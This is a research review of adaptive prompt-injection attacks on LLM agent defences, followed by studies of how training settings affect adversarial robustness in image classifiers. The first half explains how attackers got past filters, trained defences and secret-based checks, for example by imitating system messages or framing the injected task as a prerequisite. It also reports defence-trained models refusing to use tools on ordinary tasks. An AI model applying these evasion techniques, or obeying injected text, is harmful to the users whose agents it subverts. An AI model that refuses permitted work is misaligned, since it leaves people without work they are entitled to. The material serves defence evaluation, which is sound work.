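Researchers who design defences for language models have repeated many of the mistakes that weakened image defences. They often test a defence on a list of old attacks, or run a standard attack algorithm without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than that of image defences a decade earlier. In October 2025 they released a re-test of twelve defences, most of which had published attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

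### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Of the twelve defences, three change the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four filter inputs or outputs, and two use a secret that attackers supposedly don't know. Every attack followed the same cycle: propose some text, score what the defended model does with it, and use the best attempts to propose better ones. The proposals came from four sources:

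- GCG, a gradient method, which they used against only one defence because such methods are still unreliable on text
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attacks that score well, and given the methods section of the paper on each defence
- a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target
- more than 500 people, who competed online for $20,000 in prizes

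Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, but they did not tune the search settings for individual defences.

Seven of the defences can protect any model that uses tools. The table shows their results on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack comes with the benchmark. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

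| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filters | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filters | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filters | 15% | 90% | 39% |
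| PIGuard | Filters | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two other trained defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt. They also made a model protected by Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret, do the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would. These figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best.

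The choice of model can also make a defence look good. With no defence, the fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A useless defence tested on that model with the fixed attack would have scored perfectly. Ma and colleagues saw the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence.

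### Why prompts and training failed

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are both meant to keep the model's attention on the user's task. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do first to finish the user's task, and emphasising the user's task does little against this.

RPO uses a program, rather than a person, to optimise the wording of its protective text against attacks from existing methods. It still failed, so tuning a prompt automatically is not enough if the attacks used for tuning are weaker than the ones that come later.

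Hand-written instructions can fix particular weaknesses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) added a paragraph telling models to trust the main task over later text that contradicts it. Across six scenarios, this reduced successful attacks from 110 of 270 to 70. In two scenarios where attackers forged someone's authority, successes fell to zero, from 13 of 45 in one and 10 of 45 in the other. In a scenario where the model had to protect a password, successes stayed at 18 of 45. Someone would have had to notice that weakness separately and write another instruction for it.

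The three trained defences failed because their models had learned to resist only particular attacks. Most of the successful attacks on them imitated messages from the system itself. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two models shows what the training achieved. The training reduced the success rate of the fixed attack from 35% to 5%, but that of the adaptive search only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries needed for a successful attack rose from 14 to 37, which a program can still send easily.

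Nasr and colleagues compare this with adversarial training for images, which gives meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimised against the model during training. OpenAI has tried something similar with text, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training with an automated attacker made GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injections, though this is OpenAI's own assessment.

### Why filters and secrets failed

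A filter has to classify text as an attack or not, often without information about what the user wants. Many of the attacks that got through looked like routine office messages. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block many genuine messages, and the filters in the table already removed material that agents needed for ordinary tasks.

The problem is worse when users leave decisions to the agent, because the agent then has to look for instructions in the documents it reads. Ma and colleagues separated fully specified requests from open-ended ones such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list", where the list determines what the agent should do. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard 17% of the time for the fully specified requests and 54% of the time for the open-ended ones.

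Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already broken eight simple defences for agents, with success rates above 50% against each. They optimised each attack to both control the agent and evade the defence. One trained detector caught 61% of ordinary injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

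Two of these defences were meant to stop the gibberish that attack algorithms often produce. One, a filter that looks for improbable text, caught 65% of GCG's strings. When Zhan and colleagues switched to an algorithm that writes more readable text, the filter caught 1%. The other defence paraphrases incoming text, which should destroy a carefully optimised string. With this defence on the stronger agent, a standard attack succeeded 8% of the time, but an attack optimised to survive paraphrasing succeeded 54% of the time.

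Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to two small models, tested each defence alone and did not measure its effect on ordinary tasks. They report that the adapted attacks succeeded more often than attacks on undefended agents. But the attacks on undefended agents were plain injections without optimisation, so this doesn't mean the defences made the agents more vulnerable.

Defences based on secrets failed because attackers did not need to know the secret. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. The attacker found text that redefined the user's task but still let the model repeat the key.

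MELON relies on an injected instruction having the same effect when the user's request is absent. Even without a description of the defence, the search found attacks that worked only when the request was present, and it succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. With a description, it produced attacks that depended on the agent's task and succeeded 95% of the time.

### Judging success without a distance

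Attacks on language models have no agreed budget, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. This makes it hard to search for attacks and to tell whether a failed search is evidence that a defence works.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tried a published reinforcement-learning attack. For most combinations of model and defence, every attempt scored zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count these failures as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Many of the image papers were less careful and treated a failed attack as a success for the defence.

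An attacker may also learn to fool an automatic grader. StruQ's test counted an attack as successful if the model produced a certain phrase. In an early version of the attack, the attacker could choose the phrase and learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to continue repetitions, so the score went up for a reason unrelated to the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

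Prompt injections on agents are easier to judge than jailbreaks, because a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action. But AgentDojo's automatic check made some mistakes in the online contest, and human judges had to rule on appeals.

### People and programs as attackers

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, language model and defence from AgentDojo. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. With images, by contrast, simple algorithms find attacks far better than people can.

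But the comparison was between a single run of the search and a large group of people, usually hundreds. Only three people tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two cases more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. The group's advantage may therefore have come mostly from its size and variety, and Nasr and colleagues expect several runs of the search to improve its results considerably.

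In another public contest, people found weaknesses in every model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2026, attacks from that contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These were old attacks copied to new models, so the low rate is only weak evidence that the models could resist people who tried again.

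Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind attacked several models with 16 AI agents that shared notes and had 320 attempts per scenario. The agents tried to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so the target could not resist just by recognising harm. The researchers also switched off Google's defences outside the model. The most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66 of 100 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10.

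The strength of the attacking model made a large difference. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target withstood the first 150 attempts.

| Target | Attacked by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |

A test with either Flash model as the attacker would have made Gemini 4 Argon look perfect. A robustness figure can therefore go out of date when a better attacking model appears, even if the defence has not changed. Nobody has compared these agents with people on the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether people still find attacks that the best programs miss.

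### First attempts and later ones

Many tests allow the attacker only one attempt, but a real attacker can usually try again. Jain and colleagues set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another in 21 scenarios, in which the attacker had up to 15 rounds and the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the success rates had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively and were still rising.

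The attackers benefited from learning from earlier attempts as well as from having more attempts. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful sequences of attacks, which worked again 67% of the time on the original model but only 12% on the other two. A benchmark made from attacks on older models may therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable a new model is.

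Attacks can fail even after many attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent: attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The gap between 99% and 63% suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others. A 63% success rate is still far too high for an agent that can make payments.

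### Damage to ordinary work

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it worse at ordinary tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested small models, with and without defence training, on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. Models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, an earlier version of MetaSecAlign, failed at the first step in 47–77% of tasks, compared with about 3% for the original models. At that point the models had not read any outside text, so they could not have been reacting to a suspected attack. The StruQ models mostly produced commands that the system could not read, while the SecAlign models refused to use their tools.

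The effect on task completion varied widely. SecAlign reduced the completion rate from 87% to 64% on a Llama model and from 51% to 1% on a Mistral model. With StruQ, the Llama agent failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but eventually completed 80% overall. It usually recovered from the early failures, so the first-step figure exaggerates the damage.

Li and Zhao also found that the trained Llama models refused 27% or 37% of attacks, compared with 83% for the original. This is weaker evidence against the defences, because some of the attacks resembled jailbreaks by the user, which StruQ and SecAlign were not designed to stop.

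MetaSecAlign largely avoided these problems. The small version completed 86% of the tasks, and in Nasr and colleagues' tests the large version completed more ordinary tasks than the model it came from, 73% compared with 57%. So defence training doesn't have to damage ordinary performance. But adaptive attacks still defeated this model 96% of the time, so a defence that preserves ordinary performance isn't necessarily secure.

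### The case for weak filters

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Stopping casual attackers is a reasonable argument for using PIGuard, which reduced the fixed attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. The argument is much weaker for PromptGuard and Model Armor, which only reduced the success rate to 26% and 28%.

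PIGuard protected the agent but cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 74% to 39%. Its threshold might be too strict, but nobody knows how much protection a looser one would give. Casual attackers can also copy attacks published by more skilled people, and Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that this would often work until the defender changed the model or the filter.

A weak filter is most useful where attacks are common and each one does little harm. It is much less useful to a company whose agent could leak its customer database, because one successful attack may be enough to expose the data. Three of the four filters were small classifiers, so their results do not establish how well larger ones, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, can work.

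### Defences that have held up better

Other adaptive tests also show that several of the twelve defences are weak, although the attack success rates differ. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50% against defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability. Ma and colleagues reached 28% against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini with only six rounds of search per attack. Their team includes some of PIGuard's designers, who had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

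New defences are now often published with an adaptive test, but their own designers usually run it. *MINE* (2026), which removes suspicious passages from documents, was tested by its designers against a single kind of attack. When the attacker knew the defence's algorithm and settings, the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of questions and 23.2% on another. Most of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had also passed adaptive tests run by their designers.

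The defences that have done best in outside tests control what a system can do, instead of trying to recognise attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which examined each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the defender in this narrow task knew exactly which secrets to look for. Writing such a check for harmful advice is much harder.

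Progent is one of the few agent defences that two outside teams have tested with adaptive attacks and found encouraging results. It checks every tool call against explicit rules, such as who may receive an email. On GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% without a defence, and Progent reduced completion of ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL was more secure overall but usually reduced task completion more.

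Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, written specifically against Progent, succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did no better than the fixed ones. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point and say stronger, optimised attacks remain to be tried.

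Progent can also reduce hand-tuning, because a language model can write the rules and update them while the agent works. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. But injected text might manipulate the model that writes them, and Progent's designers have built such attacks.

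## Experiments on how training choices change robustness

Adversarial training has withstood re-testing better than any other image defence that lacks a proof of robustness, but its results depend heavily on settings that people choose. Two teams can use the same method on the same images and report robust accuracies several percentage points apart because one trained for longer or chose a different learning rate. Several groups have measured these effects by changing one or two settings at a time.

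### How adversarial training works

The formula that Mądry and colleagues wrote for the contest between attacker and defender is also a recipe for training. Its inner part, the maximum, is a search for the most damaging allowed change to each image. Its outer part, the minimum, is a search for weights that keep the loss low even on the changed images. Training alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of training images, often 128 of them.
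2. Run PGD to find a damaging version of each image for the current network.
3. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the altered images.
4. Go on to the next batch, and work through the whole training set perhaps 100 or 200 times. Each pass is an epoch.

The third step changes the weights, which may make a different alteration the worst one, so it isn't obvious that the step makes the network more robust. Suppose an attacker has only two options, which currently cause losses of 2.0 and 1.5. A small enough change to the weights can't make the second option worse than the first, so lowering the first loss also lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem extends this to infinitely many options, assuming that the network is smooth and the attack finds the true worst case. Neither assumption quite holds here, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked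 images still fell steadily during training.

Both searches can fail. With a large perturbation budget, networks trained against a single big step learned to resist that step but had no robustness to PGD. Some networks that could learn the ordinary task were too small for adversarial training and put every image in the same class. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network ten times as wide as the standard version against 7 rounds of PGD. It was 50.0% accurate against that attack but 45.8% accurate against 20 rounds.

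### What people have to set

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings in 21 papers that used some form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Setting | What it controls | Values in the 21 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far each step moves the weights | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Epochs | How many times training goes through the images | 30 to 300 |
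| Batch size | How many images each step uses | 32 to 256 |
| Weight decay | How strongly training pulls the weights towards zero | 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005 |
| Early stopping | Whether training ends before robustness declines | Yes in 2, no in 19 |

Researchers also choose the budget ε, the number and size of the attack's steps, and a schedule for lowering the learning rate. Some methods add further settings. The best known is the weight β in TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES minimises

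$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

where f_θ(x) is the network's output for image x. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary images. The second penalises answers that change under attack, whether or not they were right to begin with. If β is extremely large, the best solution may be to give every image the same answer, which no attack can change.

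The table shows what happened when the designers of TRADES varied β on CIFAR-10.

| β | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

If every error does equal harm, raising β from 0.1 to 1 is worthwhile when attackers alter more than about 19% of the images, and raising it from 1 to 5 is worthwhile only when they alter more than about 47%. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 improved robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. The right value therefore depends on the dataset as well as on how often attackers alter images.

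TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a larger network and β = 6, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. The gain of almost ten points seemed to come from a better training objective.

### Stopping at the right time

Most of that improvement probably came from simply stopping training earlier. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training reaches its best result partway through and then gets worse, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then fell for the rest of the 200 epochs. The network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse on new ones. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, so most people train for as long as they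 can.

| Dataset | Pixel budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The published TRADES code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues continued training to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They then tested the older method of Mądry and colleagues with the same network design and attack as the TRADES paper, keeping the best version from training. It reached 57.7%, about a point more than the TRADES paper had reported. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost all recent improvements to adversarial training.

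They also tried other common remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, blanking out parts of images and blending images together, but none worked better than stopping early. Only more data clearly helped. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, combined with early stopping, raised robust accuracy on a smaller network from about 53% to 59.8%. This fits the proofs by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can require more examples.

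A program can choose when to stop training without human judgement, as long as the attack used for checking is a good one. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. It had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the version they would have chosen using the test results.

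### A small change in weight decay

The comparison between TRADES and the older method was still unfair because TRADES also used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues ran the older method with 0.0005. Pang and colleagues trained the same network with each of the three commonly used values.

| Weight decay | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under 10 rounds of PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
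|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Raising weight decay from the lowest of the three values to the highest added more than seven points of robust accuracy under PGD and almost six under AutoAttack, the standard package of attacks. Of the 21 papers, four had used the lowest value, nine the middle one and eight the highest. A new method tested with the highest value could therefore seem to beat an older one by several points even if the method itself contributed nothing. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so anyone tuning weight decay for ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to choose the most robust value.

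Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES. On their largest network, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased its accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.6% to 54.4%. Changes of this size were enough to beat the best results then listed on the AutoAttack benchmark. When both methods used the same network and a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES beat the older method by just under two points. So TRADES seems to be an improvement, but a much smaller one than the original ten points.

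Training settings also affect each other. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under PGD attack from 56.6% to 50.2%, but raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back up to 55.5%. Someone who varied only the batch size would have wrongly concluded that large batches are bad for robustness.

The attack used to compare training settings affects which one looks best. One popular technique cuts the training attack short in the early epochs. In one version, it raised ordinary accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6% and lowered accuracy under PGD only from 53.6% to 53.2%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to 46.0%. Tested with PGD alone, the technique looked like a clear improvement. k-Winners-Take-All carried the same risk, because its designers had used weak attacks to choose its main setting.

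Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 with one perturbation budget, and they warn that their recommended values may not suit other datasets. Their results are stronger evidence for using the same training settings when comparing defences than for 0.0005 as the right weight decay.

### Several peaks instead of one

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied both the attack budget during training and the share of attacked images in each batch. They tried 50 combinations on MNIST and 50 on SVHN, training ten networks with each combination, or 1,000 in all. They used the same test attack throughout.

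On SVHN, robustness had several separate peaks with low areas between them. The best region for MNIST was somewhere else. Some of the low areas probably arose because the networks were too small to cope with strong training attacks, so robustness might vary more smoothly with larger networks. Random variation is a less likely explanation, because every point was an average over ten networks.

The most robust SVHN network the search program found had 40.0% robust accuracy but only 70.9% ordinary accuracy, compared with 99.3% for an ordinarily trained network. When set to reject any network that lost more than 14 points of ordinary accuracy, the program found a different peak, with 38.3% robust accuracy and 85.6% ordinary accuracy. This was a loss of 1.7 points of robust accuracy for a gain of 14.7 points of ordinary accuracy. Someone who started near the first peak and made small adjustments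 might never have found the second.

The best training budget was also larger than the test budget, by a factor of about 1.6 on both datasets. So even after deciding how large an attack the network should withstand, a person still has to choose the training budget.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, argue against using one training budget for all images. An image that the network already finds difficult needs only a small change to become a useful training example, whereas an easy image needs a larger one. One of their two rules sets the budget for each image to

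$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha m_i}$$

where m_i, the margin, is the probability that the network gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. Suppose ε is 8/255 and α is 0.5. An easy image with a margin of 0.8 gets a budget of about 11.9/255, and a misclassified one with a margin of −0.4 gets about 6.5/255. Fakorede and colleagues report that this made several forms of adversarial training more robust. The rule adjusts the individual budgets automatically, but people still have to choose ε, and now α as well.

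### What it costs to tune

An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as running the network three times, with one run to get the answers and the equivalent of two more to work out how to change the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the equivalent of 27 runs for a TRADES step with ten rounds of PGD, about nine times as much as an ordinary step. The attack alone accounts for 21 of those runs. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, measured up to seven times the computation of ordinary training in their own tests.

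Tuning multiplies the computing required. If five settings have three possible values each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. At seven times the computing of ordinary training, trying them all takes as much as about 1,700 ordinary training runs. A sixth setting with three values would triple that to about 5,100. Training ten networks with each combination, as Duesterwald and colleagues did, would multiply the total by ten.

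Tuning doesn't require trying every combination of settings. In experiments by Duesterwald and colleagues, three automatic search methods came close to their best results after about 50 trials, though they had only two settings to tune. Even 50 trials take as much computation as 350 ordinary training runs. A large company could do this for a small image classifier, but probably not for its largest models.

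Mendes and colleagues studied whether people who begin with ordinary training and switch to adversarial training later should use different settings for the two phases. They tested 19,208 configurations on three combinations of network and dataset, which took about 50,000 hours of graphics processor time. Allowing each phase its own learning rate, batch size and momentum (how much each step continues the previous ones) increased the number of combinations of settings from 320 to 2,560.

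With the best settings in each case, separate tuning reduced the error rate by an average of 9% on ordinary images and 5% under attack. These are relative reductions, so an error rate of 50% under attack would fall to 47.5%. The paper also reports reductions of up to 80% and 43%, but these come from comparing individual configurations, including poor ones. Separate tuning means trying eight times as many combinations, which is a lot for the average gain, although some networks gained much more.

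An attack with fewer steps can help narrow down the settings to try. Mendes and colleagues found that settings which worked well with 5 or 10 steps of PGD usually also worked well with 20. The correlation was always above 80%, and typically above 90%. With a single-step attack it was as low as 53% in some cases, mainly with large budgets. Using attacks with fewer steps made an automatic search up to 2.1 times faster, which is useful but small compared with the extra computation required by adding another setting.

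These figures don't include the work of tuning the attack used for testing. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, where some attackers are themselves trained programs. The best attack settings differ between defences, so the paper tested each defence against 2,328 trained attackers, whereas some earlier work had used 30 or 50. Testing 243 candidate defences as thoroughly would take more than 560,000 attackers.

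### Training against the wrong kind of attack

The type of attack used in training may matter more than any of these numbers. Most image experiments limit the largest change to any pixel (the ℓ∞ distance). An attacker might instead rotate the picture slightly, or make large changes to a few pixels, which keeps the sum of all changes (the ℓ1 distance) small.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that resisting one kind of attack can make a classifier vulnerable to another. They reused the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which an ℓ∞ attacker can turn all the weak features against the right class but cannot reverse the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but cannot shift all the weak ones, because shifting 10,000 of them by 0.06 each would take a total of 600.

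Suppose an input's strong feature points to class +1 and its weak features point to class −1. It could be a +1 input changed by the ℓ∞ attacker or a −1 input changed by the ℓ1 attacker. The two look the same, so any answer is wrong in one of the cases. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than ignoring the input. Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

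They point out that real images are much more complicated than this task, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. They found a milder conflict in their experiments, where they trained networks on several types of attack at once, using whichever attack worked best on each image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks' error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of networks trained against each type separately.

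An MNIST network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and Euclidean attacks did much worse, with only 52% accuracy when Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that don't rely on gradients. It had learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks, but for the other two types it had mostly learned to mask its gradients. Adversarial training can therefore cause the same false robustness that Athalye and colleagues found in other defences, even when the training attack is strong. This also casts doubt on an earlier result from Mądry and colleagues. Their MNIST network, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, seemed to resist large Euclidean changes as well, but they had measured this with PGD, which relies on gradients.

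The multi-attack figures may be too high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which presents a competing training method, notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from new random points for some of the networks.

Attackers can also combine types of perturbation, for example by using half the budget for pixel noise and half for a rotation. Tramèr and Boneh found that this lowered accuracy further than either type alone, so training against each type separately doesn't cover all the mixtures.

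People can only train against attacks they have thought of. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a set of ImageNet attacks that were not used in training, including four new ones. They found that existing defences provided "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". A better learning rate or stopping point won't fix this, because those settings improve performance against the attack already chosen.

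The ranking of defences can also depend on the attack. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for an unusual type of neural network, found that adversarial training did best under PGD, with about 69% accuracy on SVHN. Under an attack that keeps the change to the image small in Euclidean distance, the best SVHN network used randomised smoothing and had 72.6% accuracy. However, the same network with no defence was only slightly less accurate, so the second attack was probably too weak to rank the defences.

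### Whether larger networks and more data can replace tuning

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Before 2024, the best CIFAR-10 network on it had about 71% accuracy at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to 73.7% in 2024, with 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images. They trained a very large network on 500 million examples, mostly images that other models had generated, while the CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000.

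To find out how far this approach could go, they trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, the formula is

$$\text{loss}=0.48+\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}$$

where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. A second formula converts the loss to accuracy under PGD: multiply the loss by 0.75 and subtract the result from 1.26.

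With 300 million parameters and 100 million images, the loss is 0.48 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.68, which corresponds to about 74% accuracy. Using ten times as many parameters and images takes about 100 times as much computing and raises accuracy to about 81%. With unlimited parameters and data, only the 0.48 term remains, and accuracy levels off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time about 3,000 years. They conclude that better training methods and network designs are necessary.

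The formula replaced some trial and error. It showed that the previous record holder had used too large a network for its computing budget. With the same amount of computing, a network with less than a third as many parameters did about one point better. But the team still had to search for learning rates and batch sizes, and the best values changed with the amount of data. They also fixed β at 5 and used ten rounds of PGD in training, as earlier researchers had done. Fitting the formula took more than 200 training runs, so it mainly made the tuning more systematic.

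The limit of 90% is less certain than the formula suggests. It extrapolates far beyond any network trained so far and assumes that training methods stay much the same. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for other evidence by showing people the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. If people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit. But the close match may be partly luck, because there were only three participants, all members of the research team, and the attack had targeted the network rather than them.

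More importantly, some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Using the answers of the three people and GPT-4, the team judged 727 of the 2,629 images to be invalid. In some, the original object had become unrecognisable, while in others the attack had created a clear picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. So the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 can't alter what a picture shows seems to be wrong for some of these tiny images.

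This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much further apart than an attacker is allowed to move them. They compared unaltered images with each other. An altered picture of a horse can look like a deer to a person and still be closer to the original picture than to any real picture of a deer. The robust classifier in their proof would call it a horse and get a perfect score on the benchmark.

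Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. But the attack produces different images for each network, so people would have to keep checking which images are valid.

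## Experiments in automating the attack

Comparing two settings of a defence requires attacking it under both, so a program can tune a defence unattended only if it can also attack it competently. Otherwise it may pick settings that hinder its own attack but not a stronger one, as may have happened with k-Winners-Take-All.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they re-tested. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed where the defence was weak, wrote a loss function to exploit that weakness and chose a search method. When an attack failed, they used what they had learned to design the next one.

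Their evidence shows only that one fixed attack isn't enough for every defence, which is a weaker claim than the one they made. A program might still choose a different attack for each defence. They also needed no new techniques, which suggests that a program able to combine known ones could automate much of the attack.

### Four attacks with nothing to set

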